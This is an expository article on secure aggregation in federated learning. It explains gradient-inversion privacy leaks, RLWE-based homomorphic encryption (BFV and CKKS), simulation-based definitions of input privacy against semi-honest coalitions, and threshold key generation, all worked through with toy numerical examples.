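# Private averaging of client updates in federated learning: input privacy against semi-honest coalitions, and threshold homomorphic encryption

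## Federated averaging and the encryption used to protect it

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that several owners keep to themselves. Each owner, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends the resulting numbers to a central server, the aggregator, which averages them into a new shared model. McMahan and colleagues introduced the method in 2017, at first to avoid collecting training data from many places. It also suits hospitals and banks, because their raw records can stay on their own machines.

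The updates that clients send still carry information about their records. Private averaging protocols, usually called secure aggregation in the literature, compute the average while hiding each client's contribution. A stricter version hides it even if the aggregator and all the other clients pool what they see, provided that they all follow the protocol (the "semi-honest" condition).

### One training round

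A model is a long list of numbers, its parameters, written w. At the start of a round, L clients and the aggregator all have the same w.

Client i first trains locally. It takes a batch of its own records and computes the gradient g_i, which gives for each parameter the rate at which the model's error on that batch changes as the parameter changes. It then moves every parameter a small step against the gradient:

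w_i = w − η·g_i

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Clients usually take many such steps before they send anything, because communication is expensive. The client then sends the aggregator either its new parameters w_i or the change w_i − w. Both count as its update, since anyone who knows w can turn one into the other.

The aggregator combines the updates into a weighted average,

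w_new = α_1·w_1 + α_2·w_2 + … + α_L·w_L

and returns w_new to the clients, who begin the next round from it. The rounds go on until the model meets a stopping criterion fixed in advance. Setting every α_i to 1/L gives the plain average. In the usual scheme, federated averaging, the weights follow the number of training samples that each client holds, as *NL-SME* (2025) describes: three hospitals with 1,000, 3,000 and 6,000 records would get weights 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The weights are public, so the aggregator's whole job is to add up vectors after scaling them by known constants. Nothing in that job requires it to see any single w_i.

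*SoK*, a 2023 survey of cryptographic secure aggregation by Mansouri, Önen and colleagues, distinguishes two settings by the kind of client. In the cross-silo setting, the clients are a few institutions, on the order of tens, with good computers and reliable connections. In the cross-device setting, they are phones and similar devices, possibly thousands of them, that drop out between rounds or in the middle of one. Its example of the second setting is Google's work on search suggestions for its Android keyboard. An institution can keep secret keys from one round to the next and respond when the others need it, whereas a phone may take part once and never return. The encryption protocols described here come from the cross-silo setting, and some of their steps fail if a client goes missing.

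### What a single update gives away

A client is most exposed to an attacker when it takes exactly one plain gradient step. Its change is then −η·g_i, so an aggregator that knows η can divide it out to recover the gradient, as *Federated Art Chase* (2026) explains. This does not work after several local steps, or with an optimiser that adds momentum, because the change is then no longer a multiple of one gradient.

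Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, measured how much an aggregator can get from one such gradient without tampering with the model. Their network had a first layer of 1,000 neurons, each connected to every pixel of the input image. A neuron of this type computes a weighted sum of the pixels, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the result on only if it is positive. For each neuron the gradient has two parts:

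- for the weights, the sum of c_i·x_i over the images x_i that activated the neuron;
- for the bias, the sum of the c_i alone, where c_i measures how strongly the error depends on that neuron for image i.

If only one image in the batch activated the neuron, each sum has a single term, and dividing the first sum by the second cancels c_i and leaves the image x_i exactly. The aggregator has its own copy of the model, so it can compute what that image contributed to every other neuron's gradient and subtract it. If the image was one of two that activated another neuron, the same division now recovers the second. The aggregator can repeat this until no neuron has exactly one image left.

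Many of the divisions yield blends of several images, and subtracting a wrong image would corrupt every later step, so the attack tests each candidate. For every possible label, it computes the bias gradient that the candidate would have produced, and it accepts the candidate only if one label reproduces the observed value. This test also recovers the image's label.

On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, this procedure recovered on average 99.7% of the images in batches of 64, 94.7% in batches of 128, 17.5% in batches of 256 and under 1% in batches of 1,024. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it recovered 48.4% in batches of 64 and 1.7% in batches of 128. It recovered atypical images first, because they activate neurons that few other images activate, which is a problem if the atypical record belongs to a patient with a rare disease.

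These numbers hold for one gradient step, a fully connected first layer and freshly initialised weights. Under other conditions, the attacker can recover much less. In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) attacked modern image classifiers by starting from a guess and adjusting it until the gradient it produced matched the client's. The attack failed on most of the ImageNet models even when the batch held a single image. One of them, Swin-T, leaked coarse structure and colour, but with a second image in the batch the reconstruction was almost entirely noise.

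The two results are compatible. Valadi and colleagues exclude attacks that solve for the input in closed form because these typically need a server that alters the model, but the attack of Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi solves for the input in closed form without altering the model. Valadi and colleagues also do not extend their reassuring conclusion to the small networks common in medical imaging, which resemble the configurations they found vulnerable.

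Gradients can leak text too. In *FedSpy-LLM*, Meerza, Wang and Liu (2026) reconstructed clinical notes from the gradient that one client computed with the language model BERT. On a scale where 100 means that all the words match, the reconstructions scored 86.6 when the gradient came from a single sequence and 50.9 when it came from eight.

In a Swedish pilot project, two healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. The Swedish privacy authority concluded that the local model weights might contain sensitive information that another participant could reconstruct, and the project went no further. Valadi and colleagues, who recount the case, think that such decisions can be too strict or too lenient. An institution that cannot tell beforehand whether its update would reveal sensitive information has good reason to hide it from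 the aggregator. The average can leak as well, though. Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*, recovered other clients' exact sentences from the averaged gradient.

### Adding numbers without decrypting them

Ordinary encryption would protect an update on its way to the aggregator, but the aggregator would have to decrypt it before averaging. Additively homomorphic encryption removes that need. A scheme of this type has, besides the usual encryption and decryption, a procedure Add that works on ciphertexts, such that

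Dec(Add(Enc(v), Enc(w))) = v + w

The clients encrypt their updates, the aggregator adds the ciphertexts, and decrypting the result gives the sum. Client i can apply its public weight α_i by multiplying its update by α_i before encrypting it. The aggregator could instead multiply the ciphertext by a whole number, but in the schemes described below that would multiply the ciphertext's error by the same factor.

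Whoever holds the decryption key can decrypt each client's update as well as the sum. If all clients share one key, a single client can expose every client's update by passing the key to the aggregator, so the choice of who holds the key matters as much as the choice of encryption scheme.

Older additive schemes such as Paillier's can sum the client updates but do little else. Recent work mostly uses lattice-based schemes, which encrypt thousands of values at once. Morona-Mínguez, Pérez-González and Pedrouzo-Ulloa (2026), in *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation*, write that cryptographers widely believe lattice schemes can withstand quantum computers, and that most of the proposals the US standards body NIST selected for post-quantum cryptography are lattice-based.

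### Ring learning with errors

These lattice schemes are based on ring learning with errors (RLWE). They use polynomials with n coefficients, where n is a power of two, in practice several thousand. Coefficients are reduced modulo q, called the modulus, to values between −q/2 and q/2. Multiplication replaces xⁿ with −1, so the product of two polynomials also has n coefficients.

To encrypt a message polynomial m, a client needs a secret polynomial s, whose coefficients are all −1, 0 or 1. It draws a fresh polynomial a uniformly at random and a noise polynomial e with small random coefficients, and computes

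b = −a·s + e + Δm

Here Δ is a whole number called the scale. The ciphertext is the pair (b, a), and only s, e and m stay secret. The key holder decrypts by computing b + a·s, where the two products cancel, leaving Δm + e.

The security of the scheme comes from the mask −a·s + e. The RLWE assumption is that nobody can efficiently tell the pair (−a·s + e, a) from a pair of uniformly random polynomials without knowing s. If the mask looks uniform modulo q, then so does b, which is the mask plus Δm, for any m, so b reveals nothing useful about the message. The RLWE assumption has not been proven, and the privacy of every encrypted update described here depends on it.

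Without the noise e, the equation b = −a·s + Δm would be a set of n linear equations in the n unknown coefficients of s, and anyone who knew the message in one ciphertext could solve for s by elimination. Each encryption also needs a fresh a, because if a client used the same a and s for two messages, subtracting one b from the other would cancel the mask and leave Δ times the difference of the messages plus a little noise.

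A toy example shows the parts at work. Take n = 2, q = 1024 and Δ = 64, with the secret s = 1 − x. One client wants to send the values 3 and 5, so m = 3 + 5x. It draws a = 200 + 417x and e = 2 − x. The product a·s is 617 + 217x, so b = −423 + 102x, which bears no visible relation to 3 and 5. Decryption gives

b + a·s = 194 + 319x

Dividing by 64 gives 3.03 and 4.98, which round to 3 and 5.

A second ciphertext under the same s encrypts 4 and 1, with a = −350 + 60x, noise −3 + 2x and b = −481 − 344x. Anyone can add the two ciphertexts part by part without a key to get (120 − 242x, −150 + 477x). The key holder decrypts this to 447 + 385x, which equals 64(7 + 6x) plus the summed noise −1 + x. The sums the clients wanted are 7 and 6.

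Multiplying by the scale Δ moves the message into the upper part of each coefficient and leaves the lower part for the noise. If the noise outgrows the lower part, it changes the message and decryption gives the wrong result. Adding ciphertexts also adds their noise, so if the coefficients of e never exceed B in absolute value, the sum of L ciphertexts carries noise of up to L·B.

The noise must be small relative to Δ for decryption to be correct, but for security it must not be too small relative to q, because a larger q with the same noise and the same n makes the secret easier to find. Raising n restores security but makes the polynomials larger.

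Each coefficient of a message polynomial can hold one model parameter, so one ciphertext carries n parameters, and an addition acts on all n at once. With n = 8,192, a model of a million parameters fits in 123 ciphertexts. Every ciphertext consists of two polynomials whose coefficients each take about log₂ q bits, so a client sends roughly 2·log₂ q bits per parameter in every round, and a longer q increases this bandwidth.

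### How BFV and CKKS decode

The two schemes that recur in this literature, BFV and CKKS, encrypt and add as above, at least in the simplified form that *A Critical Look into Threshold Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (Morona-Mínguez, Pedrouzo-Ulloa and Pérez-González, 2024) uses to compare them. They differ in how they choose Δ and what they do with Δm + e at the end.

BFV computes exactly on whole numbers modulo a plaintext modulus t. It sets Δ to q/t, rounded down. To decode, the key holder multiplies each coefficient of Δm + e by t/q and rounds to the nearest whole number. In the toy example t is 16, and 447 and 385 become 7 and 6. The rounding removes the noise completely as long as the noise is small enough. For a fresh ciphertext the condition is

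B < q/(2t) − t/2

The first term is half the gap between neighbouring messages. The second accounts for rounding q/t down to a whole number. For a sum, L·B replaces B. The toy parameters give a limit of 24, so with noise of at most 3 per ciphertext, the condition guarantees correct sums for up to seven clients. The modulus t must also be large enough to hold the sum, or the sum will wrap around.

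Model parameters are fractions, so a client using BFV has to turn them into whole numbers before encrypting them. It might multiply each one by 65,536 and round, which turns 0.0137 into 898. After decryption, it divides by 65,536. The rounding loses some precision, but the encryption adds no further error.

CKKS works on approximate real numbers. The designer chooses the scale Δ directly, based on the precision the application needs, and the key holder decodes by dividing by Δ without rounding the noise away. The toy ciphertext then decodes to 6.984 and 6.016. The error in a sum of L fresh ciphertexts is at most L·B/Δ, so a large Δ makes it negligible for training. With ten clients, B = 20 and Δ = 2³⁰, the error is below 2 × 10⁻⁷. The modulus q must be large enough to hold Δ times the largest possible sum.

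Both schemes thus return a slightly inexact average of the real-valued updates. In BFV, the error comes from the client's rounding before encryption. In CKKS, the error includes the ciphertext noise, so the decrypted result contains some of the randomness that protects s.

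## Defining input privacy against a semi-honest coalition

A protocol that gives clients an average of their updates cannot keep those updates completely secret. Suppose three clients hold the numbers 3, 5 and 4, and a protocol tells each of them the sum, 12. Clients 1 and 2 can pool their inputs and compute 12 − 3 − 5 = 4, which is client 3's input. Better encryption would not prevent this, because they could do the same if all three had given their numbers to a trusted party who announced only the sum. A useful definition of privacy therefore has to allow a coalition to learn whatever it can compute from its own inputs and the output, and nothing more.

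Client 1 alone can compute only 12 − 3 = 9, the sum of the other two inputs. These might be 5 and 4, or 2 and 7, or 9 and 0, and a secure protocol doesn't help client 1 decide among them. If client 1 already knows that every input is a whole number from 0 to 5, the only possibilities left are 5 and 4, in either order. That inference uses only client 1's own input, the output and prior knowledge, so the definition has to allow it too.

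The subtraction works in the same way on a weighted average of model updates. The coalition subtracts its own members' weighted updates from the result, parameter by parameter, and is left with the weighted sum of the honest clients' updates. If only one client is honest, the coalition divides by that client's public weight and has the update itself. In the example, if the clients receive the sum, the limits are as follows:

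| Coalition | What it may learn about the honest inputs |
|---|---|
| Aggregator alone, without the result | Nothing |
| Aggregator alone, with the result | Their sum, 12 |
| Client 1, with or without the aggregator | The sum of inputs 2 and 3, which is 9 |
| Clients 1 and 2, with or without the aggregator | Client 3's input, 4 |

When every client receives the average, L − 1 colluding clients can always recover the remaining client's update, as the last row shows. Papers in this field often describe a protocol as secure against up to L − 1 corrupted clients, but this gives the remaining client little protection. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues treat the leak as a property of averaging that secure computation cannot change. A client's update has real protection only if at least one other client is honest and the coalition cannot predict that other client's update.

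### The secure multiparty aggregation problem

In their 2024 paper, Morona-Mínguez and colleagues set out formally what a protocol must achieve and called it the secure multiparty aggregation problem. Their statement, Definition 2, left out the aggregator, which has no private input. In 2026 Morona-Mínguez and colleagues added it. Their Definition 5 has four ingredients:

- L clients, C_1 to C_L, where client C_i holds an update w_i and receives the output;
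- an aggregator, which coordinates the computation and receives the output only in runs that call for it;
- the weighted average w* = f(w_1, …, w_L), which they call the ideal functionality;
- a static semi-honest adversary, which may corrupt up to L − 1 clients and possibly the aggregator as well.

The protocol must deliver w* to the clients, and to the aggregator where required. It must also provide input privacy, meaning that the adversary learns nothing more about the honest clients' updates than it can infer from the corrupted clients' updates and the output it observes.

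Definition 4 of the 2026 paper, which restates the 2024 version, contains a misprint. It requires that the adversary learn nothing more about the *corrupted* clients' updates than those same updates and the output imply. Every protocol meets this condition as printed, even one in which every client publishes its update in the clear, because the coalition already knows its own updates. It should limit what the adversary learns about the honest clients' updates, as Definition 2 of the 2024 paper and Definition 5 of the 2026 paper do.

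An "ideal functionality" is a thought experiment in which a perfectly trustworthy party computes f and does nothing else. The guarantee does not cover anything the problem statement makes public. In the earlier example of three hospitals, everyone can tell from the public weights that the third holds six times as many records as the first. The number of clients and the length of the updates are also public.

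### Comparing a real run with an ideal one

"Learns nothing more than it can infer" needs a precise definition before anyone can prove that a protocol satisfies it. *How To Simulate It* (Lindell, 2017) explains the difficulty using ordinary encryption. A definition cannot require that an adversary who sees a ciphertext knows nothing about the message, because the adversary may have known before seeing it that the message is English text. Cryptographers therefore ask whether the adversary does any better in the real situation than in one that is secure by construction.

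In the real execution, the clients and the aggregator run the protocol. The coalition's view consists of its members' inputs, random values and internal states, and every message they received. In the ideal execution, the clients send their updates to the trusted party, which returns w*, so the coalition has only its own inputs and the output.

The link between the two is an algorithm called the simulator. It works in the ideal execution, from the coalition's inputs and w* alone, and has to write out a complete fake view, including messages that the honest clients would have sent. Definition 16 of Morona-Mínguez and colleagues requires that for every adversary of the permitted type there is an efficient simulator Sim such that, for every choice of updates,

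Sim(corrupted clients' updates, w*) ≈ View(w_1, …, w_L)

The sign ≈ stands for computational indistinguishability. Give an efficient algorithm D either a real view or a simulated one and let it answer 0 or 1. The requirement is that

|Pr[D(real view) = 1] − Pr[D(simulated view) = 1]| ≤ μ(λ)

where λ is the security parameter and μ is negligible, meaning that it eventually falls below 1/p(λ) for every polynomial p. In practice, designers choose parameters for which the best known way of telling the views apart would take an infeasible amount of computation, often about 2¹²⁸ steps.

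This captures the informal condition because the coalition could run the simulator itself, using only its own inputs and the average. It could work out just as much from the simulated messages as from the real ones, so the real messages give it no information beyond those inputs and the average.

In the running example, let the coalition consist of client 1 and the aggregator. The simulator receives 3 and 12. It has to invent two ciphertexts, supposedly from clients 2 and 3, and a decryption that comes out at 12. It does not know whether the honest inputs were 5 and 4 or 2 and 7, and it behaves identically in both cases. If its output passes for the real view in both cases, then

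View(3, 5, 4) ≈ Sim(3, 12) ≈ View(3, 2, 7)

and the coalition cannot tell the two runs apart.

The condition must hold for every choice of updates, so D may have the honest inputs built in. Even a D designed to look for traces of a 5 and a 4 must fail to find any. Lindell adds that a single bound μ must cover all inputs. If each input could have its own bound, the bound for a particular input might give no useful guarantee at any practical λ.

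A simulator can produce convincing ciphertexts without knowing the inputs because encryption hides the difference between a real message and a string of zeros. Making the simulated decryption agree with the true average is harder, and takes up most of the security proofs for these protocols.

A protocol in which all clients share a decryption key does not provide input privacy under this definition if client 1 and the aggregator collude. Their view contains both the key and client 2's ciphertext, which decrypts to 5. If the honest inputs had been 2 and 7, it would have decrypted to 2. The simulator receives 3 and 12 in both cases, so it cannot determine which value to encrypt, and D can use the key to detect a wrong one. Therefore, no simulator exists for this protocol.

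Mansouri and colleagues reviewed 37 proposals for cryptographic secure aggregation in federated learning and judged six insecure because all the clients use the same key. One of the six is BatchCrypt, a cross-silo system that packs many gradient values into each ciphertext. A system with a shared key can still be private if each client has a private channel to the aggregator, the aggregator does not collude with any client, and the aggregator does not receive the output. Under these conditions, Morona-Mínguez and colleagues consider a shared key the simplest and most efficient choice.

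### What the adversary may do

An adversary that corrupts a client obtains everything the client has, including its update, keys, random choices and received messages. A single adversary controls all the corrupted parties and can combine their information, so a protocol that is safe against each party separately may fail against two of them together.

In a simple sum protocol, four clients with inputs 3, 5, 4 and 6 add them modulo 100. Client 1 picks a random number r and sends r + 3 to client 2, who adds 5 and sends r + 8 to client 3. Client 3 adds 4 and sends r + 12 to client 4, who adds 6 and returns r + 18 to client 1. Client 1 subtracts r and announces 18. The protocol is perfectly private against any one semi-honest client, because clients 2, 3 and 4 each receive a number that looks uniformly random, and client 1 receives only what it could compute from r and the sum. But if clients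 2 and 4 collude, they can subtract r + 8, which client 2 sent, from r + 12, which client 4 received, and learn that client 3's input is 4. They should learn only what follows from the sum and their own inputs, which is that the other two inputs total 18 − 5 − 6 = 7.

Allowing up to L − 1 corrupted clients rules out all failures of this type, whichever clients collude. Many protocols give a weaker guarantee, for example by assuming that most clients are honest. Federations of hospitals or banks are small, and a participant that doubts three of the five institutions in its federation has little reason to rely on an honest majority.

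A semi-honest party follows the protocol with its true input and properly random choices, but records everything and studies the record afterwards. Lindell calls this a very weak adversary model, because a party that deviates only by choosing its random values non-randomly may be able to break a protocol completely. Lindell also says the model can be enough when the parties essentially trust each other but want to be sure that no record of their inputs turns up elsewhere. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues argue that hospitals that know each other and can sign agreements before training starts are in roughly this position.

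A malicious party may deviate from the protocol in any way. If the clients jointly decrypt what the aggregator sends them, a malicious aggregator could send client 3's ciphertext instead of the sum, and the clients would decrypt client 3's update for it. The definition also changes. A semi-honest client uses the input it was given, so the output is fixed in advance and the simulator can receive it. A malicious client may substitute another input, so the simulator must determine which input the client effectively used.

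Mouchet, Troncoso-Pastoriza and colleagues (2021) also prove security only for semi-honest parties in *Multiparty Homomorphic Encryption from Ring-Learning-with-Errors*, on which the Vigo threshold protocol builds. They expect it would be practical for clients to prove that they had carried out their own steps correctly. Proving that the party doing the homomorphic computation had done it correctly could be significantly harder.

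An intermediate model, the semi-malicious adversary, follows every step of the protocol but may choose its random values arbitrarily, even in response to the honest parties' messages. According to Morona-Mínguez and colleagues, threshold protocols need extra noise in both setup and decryption to withstand such an adversary, but only in decryption under the semi-honest model. A designer who adds the extra noise only in decryption therefore relies on every participant having a sound random number generator.

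**Static corruption.** A static adversary chooses which parties to corrupt before the protocol starts, while an adaptive adversary can choose during the protocol, based on the messages it has seen. Security against adaptive adversaries is harder to prove because the simulator has already sent a fake ciphertext in a client's name by the time the adversary corrupts that client. The simulator must then produce a key and random values that make the fake look like an encryption of the client's true update, which ordinary encryption schemes are not designed to allow.

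The difference matters for institutions that keep their keys over months of training. An intruder might break into one hospital's server in March and another's in June. If the choice of targets does not depend on the protocol's messages, the static definition still covers this case, because counting both hospitals as corrupted from the beginning can only help the adversary. If the intruder uses what it saw in March to choose the June target, a proof for static adversaries no longer applies, though this does not by itself give the intruder an attack.

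### When the output is only approximately the average

Under the definition above, the protocol must compute w*, but a protocol based on CKKS returns w* plus a small random error. A designer can either include the error in the ideal functionality, so that the trusted party itself returns a slightly noisy average, or keep the exact average as the functionality and treat the error as a question of correctness.

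Morona-Mínguez and colleagues give the simulator the exact average w* in the ideal execution, whether the protocol uses BFV or CKKS. They bound the CKKS error with a separate correctness condition.

The definition therefore allows a coalition to learn everything that the exact average implies, even though the coalition sees only a noisy version. It does not count the CKKS error as privacy protection, so using that error to limit what the average reveals, for instance to obtain differential privacy, requires a separate argument.

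The error must also reveal nothing else. The simulator is given only w* and the coalition's own data, so it must sample its own error, and the resulting output must be indistinguishable from the real one when seen together with the ciphertexts. In the toy example of CKKS decoding above, multiplying the two decryption errors by the scale 64 gives −1 and 1, exactly the noise of the summed ciphertext. A simulator would have to produce an error that matches the noise in the ciphertexts without access to that noise. A small error is therefore not enough for a protocol that releases the raw decryption to meet the definition.

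When outputs are random, simulating each party's view separately is not enough. Lindell gives the example of two parties who should each receive an independent random sample from their combined data. If a protocol gives both parties the same sample, a simulator can still reproduce each party's view, because that view contains one random sample. Yet each party now knows the other's sample, which it should not. Lindell's definition excludes such protocols by comparing the simulated view *together with* all the parties' outputs against the real view together with the real outputs.

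Definition 16 compares only the coalition's view, not the honest clients' outputs. For an exact average this makes no difference if the protocol is correct, because the inputs determine the output. For CKKS, the simulator draws one error, but the trusted party may give the honest clients a result with a different one, and the definition does not require the two errors to match. A client that needs to be sure it starts the next round from the same model as everyone else must therefore rely on the protocol's correctness. In the Vigo protocols, the clients do start from the same model, because they all decode a single decrypted value in the same way.

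### Aggregator obliviousness and the recipient of the average

Most of the literature on secure aggregation uses an older definition, in which an aggregator receives the result and the participants do not. *Privacy-Preserving Aggregation of Time-Series Data* (Shi, Chan and colleagues, 2011) describes participants who upload encrypted values to an untrusted aggregator in every time period. The aggregator should learn the sum for each period and nothing else. For example, an electricity company may need a neighbourhood's total consumption but should not see any household's readings.

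To decrypt the sums, the aggregator holds a special key, the aggregator capability. Shi and colleagues defined security through a game, called aggregator obliviousness, between an adversary and a challenger who runs the scheme:

1. The challenger sets up the scheme and keeps the secret keys.
2. The adversary may ask for encryptions of values that it chooses. It may also ask for the secret keys of individual clients and for the aggregator capability.
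3. The adversary picks a time period and a set of clients whose keys it does not have, and proposes two lists of inputs for them. If it holds the capability and the set contains all the remaining honest clients, the two lists must have the same sum.
4. The challenger tosses a coin, encrypts one of the lists and returns the ciphertexts.
5. The adversary guesses which list it was.

The scheme is secure if no efficient adversary guesses right noticeably more often than half the time. With client 1's key and the capability, an adversary may propose the lists (5, 4) and (2, 7) for clients 2 and 3. It may not propose (5, 4) and (2, 8), because the decrypted total would reveal which list was encrypted. If it holds the keys of clients 1 and 2, each list contains a single number, and the equal-sum rule forces the two numbers to be the same. The adversary then has nothing to guess, so the definition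 gives client 3's input no protection, which agrees with the subtraction argument.

The game and the simulation condition thus allow the same inferences from a sum. In the game, however, the aggregator decrypts by itself, so clients send no messages during decryption. In a threshold protocol, clients must send partial decryptions, which could leak information. Unlike the game, Definition 16 covers these messages, because the simulator must reproduce them along with the rest of the view.

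The definitions also differ in what clients may learn. Aggregator obliviousness, as Morona-Mínguez and colleagues restate it, requires that clients who collude without the aggregator learn nothing about the result. Clients 1 and 2 could then not find client 3's input, because they would not know the total of 12 from which to subtract their own inputs. Federated learning in its usual form cannot meet this requirement, because every client needs the average to start the next round.

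It is less obvious that the aggregator needs the average. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues point out that a widely used definition of federated learning has the server coordinate the training, which it can do without reading the intermediate models. They see the habit of always showing the server the result as a legacy of sensor networks, where messages flowed only from the sensors to a collector. Their Definition 5 lets the designer decide for each run whether the aggregator sees the result, so it could, for instance, receive only the final model.

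Withholding the average from the aggregator helps protect training data, which the averages can leak, especially to a server that sees every intermediate one. This protection disappears if the aggregator colludes with even one client, since each client has the average. It also fails if the clients send their partial decryptions over a public channel, because the aggregator can then combine them to recover the average.

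Whether the aggregator receives the average also determines how strong the encryption scheme must be. If it never sees a decryption, it has only public keys and ciphertexts, and the standard requirement, IND-CPA, is enough. IND-CPA means that an adversary who chooses two messages and receives an encryption of one of them cannot tell which was encrypted. If the aggregator receives the average, it can compare a ciphertext with its decryption, which in some schemes reveals the ciphertext noise and then the key. IND-CPA-D covers this situation by also giving the adversary decryptions of honestly produced ciphertexts. A coalition of the aggregator and a client holds both the ciphertexts and the average, so the designer cannot avoid this situation by withholding the average from the aggregator.

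Mouchet and colleagues use a more general formulation with separate roles for input parties, computing parties, and a receiver. The adversary may corrupt any of these parties as long as at least one input party stays honest, and it learns the output only if it corrupts the receiver. In federated learning, the clients are both input parties and receivers, and the aggregator does the computing.

The bound of L − 1 gives more protection when the receiver is separate from the clients. Suppose ten hospitals compute a statistic for a health ministry and do not receive it themselves. Nine of them can collude with the computing server and still learn nothing about the tenth hospital's input, because they have no total from which to subtract their own inputs. If the hospitals also receive the result, the nine can recover the tenth input, as in the three-client example.

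### What the parties must have in place

The security proofs for the threshold protocols of Mouchet and colleagues and of Morona-Mínguez and colleagues assume authenticated channels, which let a recipient check who sent a message and that nobody altered it. The channels need not be secret, so the messages may travel over a public network. Authentication matters because of the limit of L − 1. If an outsider could pose as clients 2 and 3, client 1's update would be averaged with numbers the attacker made up, and the attacker could subtract them to recover the update.

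The same protocols assume a common random string, a sequence of random bits that all parties can read and none has chosen. They use it to agree on public random polynomials, like the polynomial a in a ciphertext. If someone could set a to zero, the mask −a·s + e would be only the small noise e, and anybody could read the message. The other parties would notice a zero, but an attacker could construct a polynomial that looks random but has a hidden structure only the attacker can exploit. Since semi-honest parties do not try this, Mouchet and colleagues generate the string in software by expanding a seed with a keyed pseudorandom function.

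The individual-key protocol that Morona-Mínguez and colleagues proposed in 2026 has stricter channel requirements. In the setup they describe, clients exchange random values that must stay secret from everyone else, so each pair needs a private authenticated channel. This requires 45 channels for 10 clients and 4,950 for 100. The researchers also allow other ways of carrying out this step, provided they are secure against the same adversary.

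## Running one aggregation round with threshold homomorphic encryption

The simplest way to use homomorphic encryption in federated learning is to give every client the same keys. *FedML-HE* (Jin, Yao and colleagues, 2023) does this by default. A separate server, the key authority, generates a key pair and sends it to the clients, while the aggregator receives only the public settings of the encryption scheme. In each round the clients encrypt their updates, the aggregator combines the ciphertexts, and every client decrypts the result with the common secret key.

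Sharing one secret key among the clients fails as soon as the aggregator and one client cooperate, because the client's key opens every ciphertext the aggregator holds. Both can do this while following the protocol, so the other clients cannot notice. Jin and colleagues describe the problem in their threat model, and their privacy proof avoids it by assuming that an adversary corrupts either the aggregator or some clients, never both. They must also assume that the key authority does not collude with the aggregator, since it too has the secret key.

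A hospital can also expose the key unintentionally. An intruder who copies the key from the least protected hospital can decrypt any ciphertext encrypted under it, including those the aggregator kept from earlier rounds. The risk of a leak grows with each client that joins, because each one holds a copy of the key.

*Skefl* (Zhao, 2022) keeps the shared key and tries to make the ciphertexts useless to a coalition. Each client splits its model into f + 1 pieces, where f is the largest number of clients that may collude, and sends f of them to other clients. Every client then mixes the pieces it holds before encrypting, so a coalition with the key decrypts only mixtures. Each client makes f extra transfers per round, each as large as a model. Zhao assumes that most clients are honest, so in a federation of eleven, f could be at most five.

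Threshold encryption changes who holds the key. The clients divide it among themselves, and nobody can decrypt without the others. (In the version described here all L clients must take part; other versions let a smaller group decrypt.)

### Generating the keys

Mouchet and colleagues based their protocol on a 2012 construction by Asharov and others, adapting it to RLWE. It supports general computations, for which the clients must jointly produce extra public keys for multiplying ciphertexts and for rearranging the values inside them. Producing these keys is the most demanding part of the setup. In one of their experiments, the setup required 43 MB of communication per party, about three quarters of it for the rearranging keys. An average with public weights needs only additions, so Morona-Mínguez and colleagues leave out both kinds of keys.

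In this example, three clients have the inputs 3, 5 and 4, as before. The modulus is q = 1,000, the plaintext modulus is t = 20, and the scale is Δ = q/t = 50. Each polynomial has a single coefficient, so it is just an integer. This provides no security, but the equations are the same as for polynomials with thousands of coefficients. Integers that differ by a multiple of 1,000 count as equal, as 621 and −379 do.

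Each client begins by drawing its own key share s_i, a polynomial with coefficients −1, 0 and 1, and keeps it secret. The collective secret key is the sum

s = s_1 + s_2 + … + s_L

which nobody ever computes. In the example the shares are 1, −1 and 1, so s = 1.

The clients draw their shares independently, so they do not have to communicate at this stage. But the coefficients of s can lie anywhere between −L and L, and a larger s means more ciphertext noise. According to Mouchet and colleagues, the clients might be able to generate shares of a key with coefficients −1, 0 and 1 instead, but this would require private channels.

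To encrypt under a key that nobody knows, the clients need a matching public key. They all read the same random polynomial p_1 from the common random string. Client i draws a small error e_i and publishes

p_0,i = −p_1·s_i + e_i

This has the same form as the mask in an RLWE ciphertext, so under the RLWE assumption it looks random and does not reveal s_i. Anyone can add up the published values:

p_0 = p_0,1 + … + p_0,L = −p_1·s + e_pk

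where e_pk is the sum of the errors. The pair (p_0, p_1) is the collective public key. It looks just like an ordinary public key for the secret s, because multiplying p_1 by each share and adding the products gives the same result as multiplying p_1 by the sum of the shares.

In the example, p_1 = 371 and the errors are 1, 0 and −1. Client 1 publishes −371 + 1 = −370, client 2 publishes 371, and client 3 publishes −371 − 1 = −372. These add up to p_0 = −371.

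The clients do all this once, before training starts, and can use the keys for any number of rounds.

### Encrypting and adding the updates

In the encryption described earlier, the sender used the secret s to compute the mask. Here no client has s, so each one builds its mask from the public key. To encrypt a message m, it draws a polynomial u with coefficients −1, 0 and 1 and two small errors e_0 and e_1, and computes

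c_0 = Δm + u·p_0 + e_0
c_1 = u·p_1 + e_1

The ciphertext is the pair (c_0, c_1), in which c_0 has the role that b had before and c_1 has the role of a. If someone did have s, decryption would work in the familiar way. The term u·p_0 contains −u·p_1·s, which cancels against s·u·p_1, leaving

c_0 + s·c_1 = Δm + (u·e_pk + e_0 + s·e_1)

The bracketed expression is the ciphertext noise. Two of its three terms are products of polynomials, so it is larger than the noise in secret-key encryption, which is a single small error.

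A client must draw new u, e_0 and e_1 for every ciphertext and keep them secret. Anyone who learns u can subtract u·p_0 from c_0 and read the message without a decryption key.

Client 1 encrypts its input 3 with u = 1, e_0 = 1 and e_1 = 0, and gets c_0 = 150 − 371 + 1 = −220 and c_1 = 371. Client 2 encrypts 5 with u = −1, e_0 = 0 and e_1 = 1, and gets c_0 = 250 + 371 = 621 and c_1 = −371 + 1 = −370. Client 3 encrypts 4 with u = 1, e_0 = −1 and e_1 = 0, and gets c_0 = −172 and c_1 = 371.

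The aggregator adds the three ciphertexts part by part:

(−220 + 621 − 172, 371 − 370 + 371) = (229, 372)

This is an encryption of 3 + 5 + 4 = 12 under the collective key. After decryption, the clients divide by 3 to get the average, 4.

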